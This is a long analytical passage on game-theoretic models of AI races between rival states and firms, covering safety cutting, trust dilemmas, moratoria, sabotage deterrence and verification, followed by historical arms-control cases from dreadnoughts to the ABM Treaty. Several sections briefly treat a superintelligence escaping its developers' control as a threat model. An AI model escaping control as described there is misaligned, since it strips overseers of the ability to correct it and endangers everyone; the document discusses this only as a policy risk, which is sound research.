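The coefficient ψ measures how much each state suffers when the other races. It does not explain why a state races, because racing adds 2 to the state's security in every case, and would do so even if ψ were zero and there were no rivalry. This happens because the formula gives safety no value of its own.

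When ψ is 0.5, both states are better off if both race, so there is no dilemma. When ψ is 1.5, each state still prefers to race but both end up worse off when they do, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When ψ is 1 or less, a dilemma arises only if one also subtracts the harm from misaligned AI, which the paper discusses at length but leaves out of this formula. Armstrong's model is a better test of whether rivalry erodes restraint, because its teams do value safety and give it up only because they have competitors.

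### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

In Armstrong's model, a team can have as much safety as it is willing to make sacrifices for. In practice, people also need time to learn how to make a new technology safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple picture that it credits to Carlsmith. An AI developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Deployment is safe only while the range stays ahead of the frontier. A race shortens the time developers spend at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when they reach the next one. Racing could therefore make a state less safe even if it never cancelled a test.

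*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), presents a model centred on the decision to wait. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise over time. In every round, a state can wait or deploy the strongest version of the technology it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At level 3, it can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

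In the model, safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead of the other. If the strongest version carries a 21 percent risk of disaster at each attempt, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. If researchers cut the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their strongest versions at once. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent.

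Safety research can lead states to deploy AI systems they would otherwise have held back, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. It matters most between moderate rivals. Bitter rivals are more likely to be deploying their strongest systems already, so safety research is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues apply the point to autonomous weapons, which they thought the major powers were keeping out of service partly for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability could end that restraint while the weapons were still dangerous.

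The draft also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model danger is greatest when the teams are level. Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is high, a close race can be safer than one with a capable laggard. A laggard that is only slightly behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it has a fair chance of winning that way and little chance otherwise, while one that is hopelessly behind gives up. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

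In Stafford's model, catching up brings safer technology, while in Armstrong's it only makes competition fiercer. It is hard to tell which is closer to the rivalry between the United States and China. Stafford's result is more relevant if Chinese companies narrow the gap by learning how to build reliable systems, and Armstrong's is if they do so by copying American models without the safety work behind them. In both models, more enmity never makes a race safer.

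### When knowing the rival's strength helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong's model. There the state with the higher score always wins. Here a higher score only improves its chances, according to the formula

P(A wins) = exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)],

where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead in k of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 88 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

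More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more from cutting safety when the outcome depends less on luck. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and relax, while others find that they are close and cut safety sharply. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Armstrong's warning about knowledge thus holds mainly for races in which a small lead is almost sure to win.

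Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that excitement about fast and certain progress can itself be harmful, because it persuades governments that a small lead will be decisive. In their model, the danger also grows if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it is less cautious.

Their historical illustrations are weaker than the mathematics. They use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their work on fission. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily and carried out the Trinity test in July 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But Teller's colleagues had calculated that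 this was very unlikely. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test, so a race against Germany cannot explain the decision to go ahead.

The missile race of the late 1950s is cited as an example of the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built long-range missiles in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a mistaken fear of falling behind can speed up an arms race, but the model is about rivals cutting safety, and the example does not show that American engineers made the missiles less safe.

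Newer models of competing companies give another reason to doubt that secrecy is safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms can adjust their speed as they watch each other's progress. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slow pace, because neither can tell whether the other has sped up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this kind of secrecy by assuming that rivals see a company's internal advances only after a delay. Ignorance is safest in Armstrong's model partly because its teams choose only once and never have to trust each other over time.

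### Races in which players copy success

The models above assume that states calculate well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has paid off for others. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their opponent did last.

Han and colleagues model a short race for a large prize in which ignoring safety makes development 50 percent faster. If ignoring safety carries a risk of a setback between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. Above 78 percent, the risk deters developers from ignoring safety. Below 33 percent, speed brings more benefit than harm and Han and colleagues see no case for regulation, though their measure counts only the developers' own gains and losses. In long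 races, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, the safe strategies usually win. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads against the developers' collective interest only for some combinations of speed and risk, and nobody knows whether military AI falls among them.

### What the models take for granted

All these models assume that safety slows development, or at least that a state can gain by deploying a system before it is ready. Armstrong's result changes quickly if safety takes less off a team's score. If each unit of safety takes off only half a unit, the laggard must cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader can keep twice as much. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If each unit of safety takes off a fifth of a unit or less, the leader can be fully safe. Scharre argues that armed forces have reason to believe that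 testing makes a weapon work better in battle. If it does, a state may gain military strength by being careful.

The race models also assume a finish line and one winner. This assumption suits a technology that gives its first owner lasting dominance, but is a poor fit for most military AI, since armies adopt new systems every year and can copy what works. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks to build the next fighter jet first, because the loser would be only slightly worse off. If AI advances leak to rivals within months, enmity in the model's sense is low and the pressure to cut safety is weak.

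Armstrong's model also caps e at 1, so losing is never worse than a disaster, but when e is 1, a disaster is no worse than losing to the hated rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceed that limit and find conditions under which pausing serves a state's own interest.

Finally, each state in these models is a single decision-maker that weighs its own gains against its own risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues still treat each government this way, but they assume that democracies care more about avoiding a disaster than autocracies do. Under that assumption, they find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

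Companies, military services, budget offices and legislatures all shape decisions about safety, and the people who gain from speed are often not the ones who would suffer in an accident. A model that includes only rival states would leave out pressures such as the funding deadline that led the V-22 Osprey program to skip tests. It would also leave out restraint from within a state, as when engineers refuse to approve a system or a legislature requires testing.

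## Models and arguments in which rivals hold back

Most models in which states cut safety assume that a government may be willing to accept a disaster in exchange for winning. If a disaster would harm the racing state more than victory would benefit it, the same self-interest can make rivals hold back.

### The trust dilemma

In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, illustrates the dilemma with the payoffs below. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

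| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. The same is true for B, so each state does best by matching the other. If both hold back or both race, neither gains by changing course alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma only the race is.

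A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p to A on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better for A when p exceeds 1/9, which is only about 11 percent.

The figure is low because these payoffs make a race almost as bad as being left behind. A government that expected to come through a race fairly well might value racing alone at 8 and mutual racing at 6. It would still prefer mutual restraint, at 10, but would hold back only if it were at least 75 percent sure that its rival would too.

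Each state also needs to know what the other believes. If A suspects that B does not trust it, A should expect B to race, and so A should race too. If B thinks a disaster is unlikely, B may be in a prisoner's dilemma, and A's trust would not stop it from racing. But where both states face a trust dilemma, inspections can work by showing each what the other is doing, without changing what either wants.

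### Why a race to superintelligence may defeat its own purpose

Advocates of racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to bring three dangers.

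Racing could lead to war. A decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to include a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents. A rival that saw this coming might attack data centres or chip factories before the AI system was finished, hoping to keep the conflict limited. The racing state would be safe from attack only under unlikely conditions. The rival might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. It might not know about the project, but a project of this size could hardly stay secret. It might expect to win, but then it would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage does not solve the problem, because if spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to use force.

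A state that avoided war could still lose control of the superintelligence it built. To overpower every other military and AI system, a superintelligence would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American project meant to protect democracy could make a coup at home much easier.

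Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government concerned only with survival would go ahead. If inspections lowered the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent, it would hold back.

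The argument about war is the least certain of the three. Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project. It would also make them less afraid of losing control of their own.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026 by Roussel and colleagues, makes it possible to calculate how bad a disaster must be before restraint pays. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses removes this risk but gives its rival a head start. There are three possible outcomes for each state:

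- In a safe win, it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. This is worth 1.
- In a safe loss, its rival does so. This is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1.
- In a catastrophe, both states lose C, whichever of them caused it.

C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing to an enemy.

Two thresholds decide what a state does. Let s be the safety level of a racing state (here 0.85), q the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about who will win. The head start from racing is h = (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses if its rival pauses when

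C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−h)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^h − 1) × q − 1.

Take two equal rivals, so that q is 0.5, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. The formulas give each state these payoffs:

| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
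| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

C is the ratio of the harm from a disaster to the benefit of a safe win. When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, it becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state pauses if it thinks there is about an even chance that its rival will pause too. When C is 10, a state pauses even if it is certain that its rival will race.

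The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose it leads by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4, but the laggard pauses too only when C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Above 3.6, both states pause and neither has to trust the other, whereas equal rivals need trust until C reaches 8.9.

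A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for equal rivals drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the winner also makes restraint easier. If σ doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 1, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading, because in the formulas a state that pauses can still win, and without any risk. If both states pause, one of them eventually gets the prize, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each of two equal rivals. The model therefore describes slow and careful development better than a lasting ban, under which nobody would win.

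Nobody has measured C either. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, open letters and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But a government can sign such a statement without deciding how much power it would give up to reduce the risk. Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

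### Two developers who can change speed

Real developers can slow down, watch each other and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for a full race. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a company racing at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced company stays within what is known to be safe. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

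Each company's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version, the risk per unit of time beyond the safe limit is a constant, λ. Three results are possible:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both a race and a safe pace are stable.
- If λ is higher still, a safe pace is stable and an unconditional race is not.

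These limits come from comparing the risk with the reward for speed. Racing is faster than the safe pace by 1 − g. If both companies speed up, each unit of extra capability raises profits at a rate of only α − β, because their gains partly offset each other. If the rival is racing anyway, a company gains at the full rate α by racing too.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is 0.9 and future profits are discounted at a rate of 3, the safe pace is worth 0.40 to each company and a race is worth about 0.34. Both companies prefer the safe pace, but each would still race if it expected the other to.

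Fiercer competition can help here, unlike in Armstrong's model. With a higher β, companies gain less from a joint race. This lowers the first limit, so they can sustain restraint at a lower level of risk, although a race is still possible.

One company can slow down before the other. A leader at the safe limit can slow to the pace of safety research while its rival races to catch up, after which they advance together. If the companies are already too far beyond the limit, they lose too much by waiting and both race, so delay can eliminate the chance of restraint.

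The threat that any cheating will start a permanent race can keep both companies at the safe pace. The threat weakens if companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, restraint survives if cheating stays hidden for no more than about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing company needs to raise its capability by 1. If the risk falls from 0.9 to 0.6, this limit drops to about 0.09 units, so restraint requires very quick detection when the risk is moderate.

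Fudenberg and Koh say that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Like companies, states can be harmed by the same disaster, watch each other and respond to cheating. Governments also answer for harm to their populations, which should make them more cautious than companies that lose only profits. But both companies in the model earn more when both advance, while a state that cares only about relative power would gain nothing from joint progress. Monitoring would also be harder, because a government would have to let foreigners learn about its most secret projects, while a company can reassure a competitor by inviting independent evaluators into its laboratory. The model also doesn't allow either company to use its lead to put the other out of business.

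### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat attacks on AI projects as a danger of racing, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the threat of such attacks as a way to prevent a race. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, others would sabotage its project, for example through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by destroying data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try.

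The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state got 4 by racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If successful sabotage would reduce the 4 to 1, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint when sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Deterrence can therefore work even when sabotage might fail, but only if a rival can see the project and is willing to attack it.

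Detection is the most basic difficulty. In the volume on AGI from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, Karl Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI precisely. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not a better training method. An attacker could therefore wait too long or strike a project that posed no threat.

States would also have to decide what justifies an attack, and AI has no obvious equivalent of an army crossing a border. Mueller notes that a clear red line makes a threat more believable but lets a rival safely go right up to it. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to act when others crossed their red lines.

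Another problem is that an attack small enough to hide may achieve little, especially against an industry as large as America's, while a large one risks war between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they add that leaders might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

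Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and using inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary ones. Mueller also cites their paper for the idea of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure rivals. He argues that this would be hard to arrange in an industry spread across many private firms. Inspections would help most with detection. But states that could agree on inspections might also be able to agree on limits, and would then have less need for sabotage.

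### The commitment problem

Rivals that both prefer restraint may still fail to agree on it. The political scientist James Fearon gave the classic explanation in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War is costly, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. But if one side is about to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise to respect the settlement afterwards.

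Suppose states A and B are dividing benefits worth 100, and A is on course for a decisive lead in AI. If B attacks now, each side can expect 30 after losses from the fighting. If B waits, A will later be able to impose terms that leave B with 10. A would promise B 40 in return for peace, and B would accept if it could rely on the promise. But once A has its lead, nothing forces it to give B more than 10. B therefore attacks now, and both get less than they would have had under the settlement.

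Inspections cannot fully solve this problem, because they show only what A is doing today. They help if they reveal a violation early enough for B to respond before A's lead is decisive. The threat that supports a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same weakness. The companies in the model fear the race that would follow cheating, but a state that had already gained control over its rival by cheating would have no race to fear.

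Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then use its lead to set up an international safety regime. The plan depends on China accepting that Washington would offer fair terms after winning. Rendall and colleagues object that it also assumes China would not attack before the United States had won. They mention that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, but a state would need that help before its rival gained a decisive lead.

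### Whether a lead in AI could be decisive

Fearon himself doubts that AI would allow one nuclear power to dictate terms to another. In his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House volume, he argues that a state would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons near the attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

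If Fearon is right, the commitment problem is much smaller for the United States and China, because the state that fell behind could still refuse terms that threatened its vital interests. His argument also weakens the case that a race would be self-defeating because it would provoke a preventive war. It does not remove the danger of losing control of AI, on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

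Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a perfect first strike may still attack. He therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI when its rival already feels insecure.

Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race could make them safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and gives governments little time to understand a crisis. Kreps assumes that governments can observe rivals' progress, but she acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its work while its rival hides its own. Her argument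 is therefore weak if racing makes states more secretive, as Rendall and colleagues expect.

There is a similar disagreement about arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say that limits are hardest to verify when military and civilian uses look alike and are closely connected. Inspectors then have to see so much that they also learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone" and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware.

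*The Manhattan Trap* applies Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work on the same two conditions and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. It accepts that states probably cannot control AI in general, but argues that a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs the largest data centres, and that economies would not yet depend on it. This argument is less convincing if companies build superintelligence by gradually improving commercial models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

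### The facts that decide between the models

The probability of a disaster remains very uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent estimate partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the risk from racing is only 5 percent, the harm from a disaster must be at least 2.9 times the value of winning for equal rivals to agree to pause, up from 1.6 times at 15 percent. A government that considers the risk negligible has little reason to pause.

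The effect of the prize is less straightforward. In Roussel's model, a larger winner's advantage always makes restraint harder. Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI powerful enough to give one state dominance would also be unusually dangerous to build, so the danger would rise with the winner's advantage. Fearon's argument implies a smaller prize and therefore less reason to race. These claims conflict over what superintelligence could do to a nuclear-armed state, which nobody can test in advance.

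Whether states can detect cheating in time depends on what they need to observe. Brundage thinks inspectors could account for most of the world's computing capacity, because only a few firms make the most advanced chips and large data centres use a lot of power. Outsiders would find it harder to tell what a known data centre is being used for, or whether a developer has found a way to get more from the same chips. If developers learn to train superintelligence with far fewer chips, or across many small sites, a state could break an agreement without building anything visible by satellite.

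## Restraint in earlier arms races

Race models show when rational governments would give up restraint, but not how often real ones have done so. Some past rivals dropped promises within months of signing them, while others left a weapon unused through a world war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, compares many such cases. It concludes that competing states usually arm without limits, so successful restraint needs more explanation than its failure.

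### Battleships before 1914

Germany passed laws for a large new navy in 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He thought Britain would have to treat Germany as an equal once it could no longer destroy the German fleet without ruinous losses, though he did not expect that fleet to defeat the Royal Navy.

Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship equal to two or three older ones, and Germany decided to build three ships of the new type a year. But in December 1907 the British Admiralty proposed cutting its programme to two large ships. Germany raised its rate to four a year in 1908, and that December the Admiralty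 asked for at least six.

A mistaken forecast made the British response larger. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that in November 1908 German yards were already gathering materials for ships not due to be started until April 1909. At least one early order had an innocent explanation, since a shipbuilder in Danzig had asked for it to avoid laying off workers. But in March 1909 the British government warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in 1912, although Germany said it would have 13. According to a question in Hansard (1911), the record of Parliament, the prime minister had given this possibility as the only reason for seeking power to build four extra ships. The government decided in July 1909 to build them. The navy minister told the Commons that by March 1910 Germany had 13 such ships complete or under construction and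 had apparently not yet ordered the next four (Hansard, 1910).

Talks also failed. When the British war secretary visited Berlin in February 1912, Germany offered to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war that Germany had not started. Britain already had superiority and saw no reason to promise neutrality in return for it, while Tirpitz could block any compromise on the German side. When Britain entered the war in 1914, it had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26.

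According to 1914-1918-online, the naval race between Britain and Germany did not cause the decision for war. It did make each country more hostile and suspicious. Britain gave up a planned cut after Germany sped up its shipbuilding, which partly supports the claim that competition erodes restraint. But shipbuilders, newspapers and popular navy leagues also pushed for more ships in both countries, and the restraint that the two countries lost was over spending and the number of ships.

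### Submarines

The law of the sea required a submarine to surface, give warning and bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany tried to follow this rule early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed freighter. Germany then turned to unrestricted sinking, which helped bring the United States into the war. States nevertheless repeated the rule in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and in a protocol of November 1936, to which Germany became a party. By July 1938, 11 countries had signed the protocol and another 37 had joined, according to Hansard (1938).

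The rule broke down within five months of the outbreak of war. The International Military Tribunal, which tried German leaders at Nuremberg, reconstructed the steps in its judgment on Karl Dönitz, the commander of the German submarines:

- In the first weeks, Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Dönitz ordered attacks on ships that sailed in convoy, refused to stop or used their radios. From 21 September 1939, German submarines could also attack any ship sailing without lights at night in the English Channel.
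- On 1 October, Britain announced that merchant ships had orders to ram submarines if possible.
- On 17 October, Dönitz ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.
- On 24 November, Germany warned neutral ships that they were no longer safe around Britain and the French coast.
- By 18 January 1940, German submarines could sink neutral ships without warning near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that a mine had done it. American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships were exempt.

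Each side could justify its steps. A merchant ship that reports submarines is part of the enemy's defences, and a submarine that surfaces beside an armed one may not survive. But a merchant ship that expects an attack without warning has good reason to carry a gun. This security dilemma left almost nobody able to obey the rule safely. The exemptions suggest that Germany still feared offending powerful neutrals after it had stopped respecting the law.

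The American decision was different because it did not respond to anything Japanese submarines had done. About four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup and Holwitt, 2010) describes the navy's preparations. An admiral recommended the policy in March 1941, and the navy's General Board rejected it. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, kept the report and let his commander in Asia know what to expect. He did not raise the matter with the State Department, which he knew would refuse. No surviving document appears to show that political leaders took part in the decision.

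The rule had limited the navy's preparations for years before the war. American submarine commanders had trained to fight warships and had developed few tactics against merchant shipping. But the navy abandoned the rule on the first day of war. The International Military Tribunal found that Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but did not base his sentence on that, partly because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

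### The bombing of cities

A 1907 convention prohibited bombarding "undefended" cities, but it offered little protection once it became clear how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers. On 1 September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring powers not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but Germany and Britain spared each other's cities for almost a year. Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's restraint to fear that Britain would reply in kind.

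Restraint weakened in May 1940, when Germany bombed Rotterdam and Britain began to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr. On 24 August German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin the next night. On 7 September Hitler began the Blitz, which killed at least 40,000 civilians in eight months. On 14 February 1942 the British Air Ministry directed its bombers to attack the morale of Germany's civilian population, especially its industrial workers, a policy that became known as area bombing.

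Lamberth and Scharre treat the mistake of August 1940 as the point when restraint collapsed, and conclude that states find it hard to keep rules that their forces can break by accident. Their account explains the Blitz better than it explains area bombing, which came 18 months later. By then Britain had learned that its bombers could rarely find anything smaller than a city at night. A government study in 1941 found that only one in three crews that claimed to have attacked a target had come within five miles of it. Britain had few other ways to strike Germany, and its inaccurate bombers could still be useful if they aimed at whole cities.

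Governments kept bombers and submarines but tried to regulate how their forces used them. Both attempts failed because obeying the rules made the weapons much less effective.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were planning another generation of battleships. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, built or under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most battleship construction for ten years.

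According to Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022), the main motive for the treaty was to avoid an expensive race. The treaty had no provision for verification, perhaps because governments assumed they could watch one another's shipyards, where battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

Japan accepted 60 percent of the American tonnage, although Germany had refused to settle for second place a decade earlier. One reason is that Britain and the United States promised in exchange not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. Germany had asked for British neutrality and got nothing. Unlike the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, Japan's decision gives some support to Ferguson's hope that China might accept limits while it is behind in AI, if the United States also gives something up.

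The rivalry continued after the treaty but moved to cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until another treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the first treaty, and the main limits expired at the end of 1936. By 1940 Japan's combat fleet exceeded a million tons. Restraint had lasted about 14 years and saved a great deal of money, but it ended too soon to prevent a war in the Pacific.

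### Poison gas and blinding lasers

The Hague declaration of 1899 banned only gas delivered in projectiles. Germany complied with the declaration's wording when it released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Germany's enemies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the ban, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first.

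Both sides had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War. In May 1942 Winston Churchill publicly warned that Britain would drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. CNAS notes that Germany murdered people with gas on a vast scale but never used it against powers that could retaliate in kind. Germany had developed nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In 1909, overestimating a rival had led Britain to build more battleships. Germany's similar error supported restraint because Germany feared retaliation and had no need to match the Allies.

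The gas ban was also easier to keep than the limits on bombing. It covered every use, so neither side had to judge whether the other had chosen a lawful target. It was also hard to break by accident, whereas a bomber crew could hit the wrong city through bad navigation. Gas had some military value, since even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, but not enough to make reprisals worth suffering. Governments held back only from using gas and kept making it throughout the war.

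States adopted the ban on blinding lasers in October 1995, as a protocol to the CCW, before any army had used such weapons widely. It prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Because the rule depends on a weapon's purpose, not its power, technical progress has not made it obsolete. It still permits "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily and give an army much of the same advantage. The ban has held so far, but states gave up very little, so it is almost no evidence of whether rivals would forgo a weapon they thought they needed.

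### Nuclear tests and missile defences

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed them on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. The three governments then tried to agree on a complete ban, but could not settle how many inspectors might enter Soviet territory to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. In August 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the others' territory. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty protected people from fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons.

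In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites. In 1974 they cut this to one site with 100 interceptors. A wider defence would have encouraged the other side to build more missiles to get through it. It might also have tempted the defender to strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop a weakened reply. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying. The Soviet Union seriously breached the treaty by building a large radar in Siberia, which it admitted in 1989 was a violation, but the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. While limiting defences, both sides still fitted their missiles with several warheads each.

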